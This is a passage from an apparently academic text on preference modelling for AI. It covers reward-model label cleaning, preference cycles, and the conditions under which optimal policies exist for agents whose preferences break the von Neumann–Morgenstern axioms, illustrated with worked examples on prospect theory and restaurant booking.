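If most cycles in the data are mistakes, developers could keep the reward model and clean the labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million comparisons, kept 26 million after checking, and trained eight reward models using only the Bradley–Terry formula.

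In the first stage, which covered about a million comparisons, human annotators checked labels under a strict protocol. For example, they had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run before judging it. The researchers then trained a reward model on the data so far and looked for its errors. For each error, they retrieved up to eight similar comparisons from the unchecked pool. Several language models labelled these, using similar human-labelled comparisons as a guide. The researchers repeated this process eight times.

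The second stage checked the remaining millions of labels without human help. It kept a label if the reward model predicted the same one with high confidence. Less certain cases could be sent to language models to be checked again.

The filter was meant to improve labels in general, but a filter like this also affects cycles. No set of scores can agree with all three labels in a cycle, so the reward model must fail to support at least one of them. That label becomes a candidate for rechecking, whether the cycle came from a mistake, from disagreement or from a real cyclic preference. The data that pass such a filter will therefore tend to fit a reward model better than the original data.

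On RewardBench 2, a Skywork model with 3 billion parameters scored 74.7, while the highest-scoring hybrid from Huang and colleagues, with 8 billion, scored 71.25. Both build on Meta's Llama models, though on different versions. Adding a cyclic term to the 8-billion-parameter model had raised its score by only about one point, so for tests like this one, better labels seem to matter far more than a richer model of preference. But these tests mostly measure whether a model can identify the better answer when there is one, so they cannot show that the cycles were errors.

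Changing a few labels can also remove a weak cycle. Suppose annotators compare each pair in the example 100 times. If 11 of the 300 labels change from a over b to b over a, b leads a by 51 to 49, and the majorities rank b first, c second and a third. A few careless annotators could have caused a cycle this weak, and that explanation is often plausible because people's ratings of the same text vary so much.

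Asking the same annotators again, with more time, would help to show whether the cycle came from carelessness or disagreement. If it came from carelessness, it should shrink. If it came from disagreement, each annotator will give much the same ranking as before, and the pooled cycle will remain. In that case, changing labels to remove the cycle would overrule people who had made no mistake.

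## Acting over time on preferences that break the axioms

An AI system that books a journey or holds a long conversation acts many times, and each action affects what it can do later. A preference relation can still guide such a system if we treat everything that happens from start to finish as a single outcome, so that the system chooses between lotteries over whole histories. But it has to act one step at a time, and some violations of the vNM axioms leave it without a policy that is best at every step.

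### Policies as lotteries over histories

A history is the sequence of observations and actions so far. In a conversation, the observations are the user's messages and the actions are the system's replies. A policy assigns a probability to every possible next action for each history. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) study this setting with finitely many observations and actions and a fixed number of steps.

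Write D^π(h) for the lottery over complete histories that results when the system follows policy π from history h onwards. If h is already complete, D^π(h) gives h for certain. Otherwise,

D^π(h) = Σ π(a|h) P(o|h, a) D^π(h, a, o),

where the sum runs over all actions a and observations o, and P(o|h, a) is the probability that o follows. The lottery at each history is therefore a mixture of the lotteries one step later.

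We can now define an optimal policy without using rewards. A policy π is optimal if D^π(h) ⪰ D^π′(h) for every other policy π′ and every history h that could occur. This definition is demanding because the policy has to be best both at the start and after anything that might happen later.

### Completeness and transitivity are not enough

Colaço Carr and colleagues construct a complete and transitive relation with no optimal policy. In a version of their example, a system acts twice, each time either waiting or pressing a button. After each action, a light turns red or green with equal probability. The relation ranks lotteries by the expected number of presses. More presses are better if every history in the lottery begins with the system waiting and seeing green, and fewer are better otherwise.

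At the start nobody knows what colour the light will be, so fewer presses are better and the best policy never presses. But once the system has waited and seen green, every history still possible begins that way, so it should press, which means no policy is best both at the start and after seeing green.

The relation in this example violates a condition that Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency. For all lotteries p, q and r and every α strictly between 0 and 1, consistency requires that

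if p ⪰ q, then αp + (1−α)r ⪰ αq + (1−α)r.

Consistency is half of the independence axiom, which also requires the reverse implication. It allows mixing two lotteries with a third to turn a strict preference into indifference, but not to reverse it. Suppose someone ranks safe lotteries by expected utility, ranks any lottery that risks disaster below every safe one, and compares risky lotteries only by their chance of disaster. They prefer a good safe history to a mediocre one but become indifferent once both are mixed with the same chance of disaster, so their preferences satisfy consistency but break independence.

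### Why consistency is enough

If a relation is complete, transitive and consistent, there is an optimal policy that never randomises. The proof works backwards from the last step. At each history, one action is at least as good as all the others, because there are finitely many actions and the relation is complete and transitive. The proof fixes that action and moves back one step.

Any other policy gives a mixture of continuations, none better than the fixed ones. We can replace them with the fixed ones, one at a time. By consistency, no replacement makes the mixture worse, so by transitivity the final mixture is at least as good as the original. Randomising between actions does not help, because a mixture of lotteries is never better than the best of them. Repeating the argument at each earlier step gives a policy that is optimal at every history.

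This proof does not use continuity, because it only compares a finite number of lotteries at each step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern proof uses continuity to assign each outcome a number. Without continuity, there may be no utility function and so no numerical reward, but the system can still find the best action. For example, a system that puts safety first and uses money only to break ties has an optimal policy, although no single reward represents its preferences.

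*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this to problems with no fixed end. It keeps independence and drops continuity, so utilities become lists of numbers that the system compares in order. If there is one infinitely bad outcome and preferences between safe lotteries are continuous, two numbers are enough: the probability of avoiding that outcome and the expected utility if it is avoided. When the future counts for less with each step, there is a policy that is optimal from every state, depends only on the current state and never randomises.

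A limit on risk works differently from strict priority for safety. Suppose a designer allows at most a 5 per cent chance of harm. One action earns 10 with a 10 per cent chance of harm, and another earns nothing with no chance of harm. A system that cannot randomise must take the second action and earn nothing, while one that chooses between them by tossing a coin earns 5 on average with a 5 per cent chance of harm. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that preferences with such limits violate independence as well as continuity.

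### When rewards add up

Most planning methods assume that each step brings a reward and that the value of a history is the sum of its rewards. The four vNM axioms do not guarantee this. They imply that each complete history has a utility, but there may be too many histories to list. If each step has ten possible combinations of action and observation, there are 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, work out what else is needed. Their first condition, memorylessness, is that the past does not change how a person ranks possible futures from the current state. Adding the same step t to the start of every future then leaves the ranking of lotteries over futures unchanged. Since a vNM utility function is unique up to its scale and zero point, the utilities with and without t can differ only in those two respects. So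 for every future τ,

u(t, τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with m(t) > 0.

Each step therefore has a reward r and a multiplier m on everything that follows. If the multiplier is the same number below 1 at every step, this is ordinary discounting. But the multiplier can also vary from step to step. A hiker who sprains an ankle might enjoy the rest of the holiday half as much, so the sprain has a multiplier of one half.

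To get a plain sum of rewards, the multiplier must be 1. This requires a stronger condition, additivity, under which changing the past makes no difference even if that past occurs in only part of a lottery. For all pasts h and k that lead to the same state, all lotteries p and q over futures from that state, and all lotteries r and s,

αhp + (1−α)r ⪰ αhq + (1−α)s if and only if αkp + (1−α)r ⪰ αkq + (1−α)s.

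The hiker's preferences violate additivity. The hiker doesn't mind whether a coin gives them a fine day on heads or on tails. Now suppose that, either way, they first sprain an ankle if the coin lands heads. Additivity requires them to remain indifferent, but they now prefer the fine day on tails, when they can enjoy it fully.

Memorylessness often fails too, but a designer can sometimes restore it by adding information to the state. Someone who needs $1,000 for rent may take more risk with $600 than with $950. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) add the rewards received so far to the state. They prove that backward calculation can then maximise the expected value of any utility function of the total reward, if the number of steps is limited and there is no discounting. They also trained a single system to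 reach various target scores in Pong.

A system with limited memory may have to treat different histories alike. Colaço Carr and colleagues also show that such a system can act optimally under a consistent relation only if, for each set of histories it cannot tell apart, some action is best after all of them.

People cannot compare infinitely long histories directly, so a designer also needs to know which comparisons of shorter histories to ask for. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives two axioms under which a person's preferences between unfinished histories determine their preferences between lotteries over infinite histories.

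### A ticket with two stages

Probability weighting causes a problem that keeping a record of past rewards cannot solve. Suppose a client's preferences follow cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 parameters. The client has a ticket with a 25 per cent chance of reaching a second stage, where the holder chooses between a sure 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. An AI system has to decide on the client's behalf whether to accept an offer of 800 for the ticket.

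| Policy | Lottery at the start | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the ticket | 800 for certain | 359 |
| Keep it, then take the 3,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 334 |
| Keep it, then gamble | 20% chance of 4,000 | 386 |

A system that works backwards starts with the second stage, where the client prefers the sure 3,000, and plans to take it. Under that plan, keeping the ticket is worth 334, so the system sells it. But the client would rather keep the ticket and gamble, which they value as much as a sure payment of about 870. Working backwards therefore costs the client about 70.

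The method fails because preferences that show the common ratio effect are not consistent over time. Gambling is best when judged at the start, but taking the 3,000 is best when judged at the second stage, so no policy is optimal at both stages.

Including past rewards in the state does not help, because the client has received nothing by the second stage and the relevant history is a risk that did not materialise. In more complicated problems, the weight of a prize in one branch also depends on the prizes available in other branches, so the best action there can depend on the system's plans for the others.

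Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. They call an objective indifferent to mixtures if, whenever one way of continuing is at least as good as another from every starting state, it is also at least as good when the starting state is random. This condition is close to consistency. For any objective that violates it, there is a problem in which a system correctly values an optimal future and uses those values to pick the best action at each step, yet ends up with a worse policy than it could have had.

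A designer could have the system choose a whole policy at the start and carry it out. The system would then gamble at the second stage, even if the client by then prefers the 3,000. The dispute over whether the client would be wrong to abandon the plan is the same one that arises in the argument for independence.

Another approach applies the prospect-theory formula afresh at each stage. This avoids changes of plan but no longer represents the client's original preferences. The gamble scores 898 at the second stage, and multiplying by 0.291, the decision weight for a 25 per cent chance of reaching it, gives 261 at the start. The same lottery presented in a single stage, as a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, scores 386.

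### Planning with cumulative prospect theory

In *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) choose the whole policy at the start. A Markov decision process is a decision problem in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. In the main version of their problem, the payoff depends only on which final state the system reaches.

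In one example, a person finds a coupon for either of two bets. The safe bet gives a 95 per cent chance of €20. The risky bet costs €5 and returns €55 with probability 51 per cent, €5 with probability 5 per cent and otherwise nothing. The risky bet has the higher expected gain, at €23.30 against €19, but prospect theory favours the safe one. With two coupons, maximising the expected gain means taking the risky bet twice, while prospect theory recommends one bet of each kind. A planner that applied prospect theory to each coupon separately would take the safe bet both times.

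The algorithm relies on the fact that a policy's score depends only on the lottery it produces:

1. Find the set of lotteries that policies can produce. This set is a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and a computer can approximate it in time polynomial in the size of the decision problem.
2. Search the set for the lottery with the highest prospect-theory score.
3. Recover a policy that produces this lottery.

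The search is the hard part because probability weighting can create several local peaks in the score. Brihaye and colleagues divide the space of possible probabilities into small cubes and test one lottery in each cube that overlaps the set. If the cubes are small enough, no lottery in a cube scores much higher than the tested one.

For a fixed precision, the method's running time is polynomial in the size of the decision problem but exponential in the number of different payoffs. With cubes of side 0.01, four payoffs require up to 10⁸ cubes and ten require up to 10²⁰. This could be practical for a bet with a few prizes, but not for a language model if every text is a separate outcome. These figures are upper bounds for this method, so they don't rule out a faster one.

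The bound also assumes that the weighting functions have a maximum slope, but the 1992 functions become infinitely steep as probabilities approach 0 or 1. They are still continuous, so a finer grid would work, but the stated running time would not apply directly.

The best policy may have to randomise, which is never necessary under a consistent relation. Suppose the client can choose between a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 5 per cent chance of $400. With the 1992 parameters these score 24.2 and 25.7, but tossing a coin to choose between them scores 30.1. The coin toss halves the chance of $400 but lowers its weight only from 0.132 to 0.091, so the client keeps most of the appeal of the large prize and also has a 25 per cent chance of $100.

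Brihaye and colleagues prove that the policy does not need to depend on the path to the current state. In the two-coupon problem, though, the state has to include the result of the first bet, because the payoff depends on the results of both bets.

### Cycles make the order matter

Suppose again that a person prefers restaurant a to b by a margin of 1, b to c by 2, and c to a by 3. A booking system can book restaurant a now or keep looking, in which case it must then choose between b and c.

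A system that works backwards expects to choose b at the second step, because the person prefers b to c. The person also prefers a to b, so the system books a immediately. But the person prefers c to a, and c was available. If b comes first, followed by a choice between c and a, the system books b. If c comes first, it books c. The system always takes the first restaurant on offer, so whoever sets the order decides where the person eats.

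If the system can randomise and considers whole policies, the minimax argument still guarantees that a maximal lottery exists at the start. The only maximal lottery here gives a, b and c with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. To produce it, the system books a with probability 1/3. If it keeps looking instead, it then chooses b with probability 3/4 and c with probability 1/4.

But once a is no longer available, the person prefers b to any chance of c. The system should then book b for certain, which would change the lottery it chose at the start. So some policy is unbeaten at the start, but no policy is optimal at every history.

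### Gaps leave many policies unbeaten

If the person doesn't rank some lotteries against each other, there may be no policy that is at least as good as every other. The system can still look for policies to which the person prefers no alternative, but there may be infinitely many.

An example from Brihaye and colleagues has two goals and three actions. The first action reaches each goal with probability 0.5. The second reaches only the first goal and the third reaches only the second goal, each with probability 0.8. If the person has no view on how to trade one goal against the other, all three actions are unbeaten, and so is any mixture of the first action with one of the others. The first action beats a coin toss between the second and third, which reaches each goal with probability 0.4.

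Choosing an unbeaten action at every step does not guarantee an unbeaten policy. Suppose the system faces this choice on two days, and the person values each goal by the expected number of times the system reaches it. Taking the second action on one day and the third on the other gives 0.8 expected successes for each goal. Taking the first action on both days gives 1.0 for each, which is better by both of the person's utility functions.

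The system can prevent this loss by giving the two goals the same positive weights on both days, but then it settles the trade-off itself. To leave the trade-off to the person, it could instead compute the unbeaten policies for both days together, let the person choose one, and keep to that policy on the second day.
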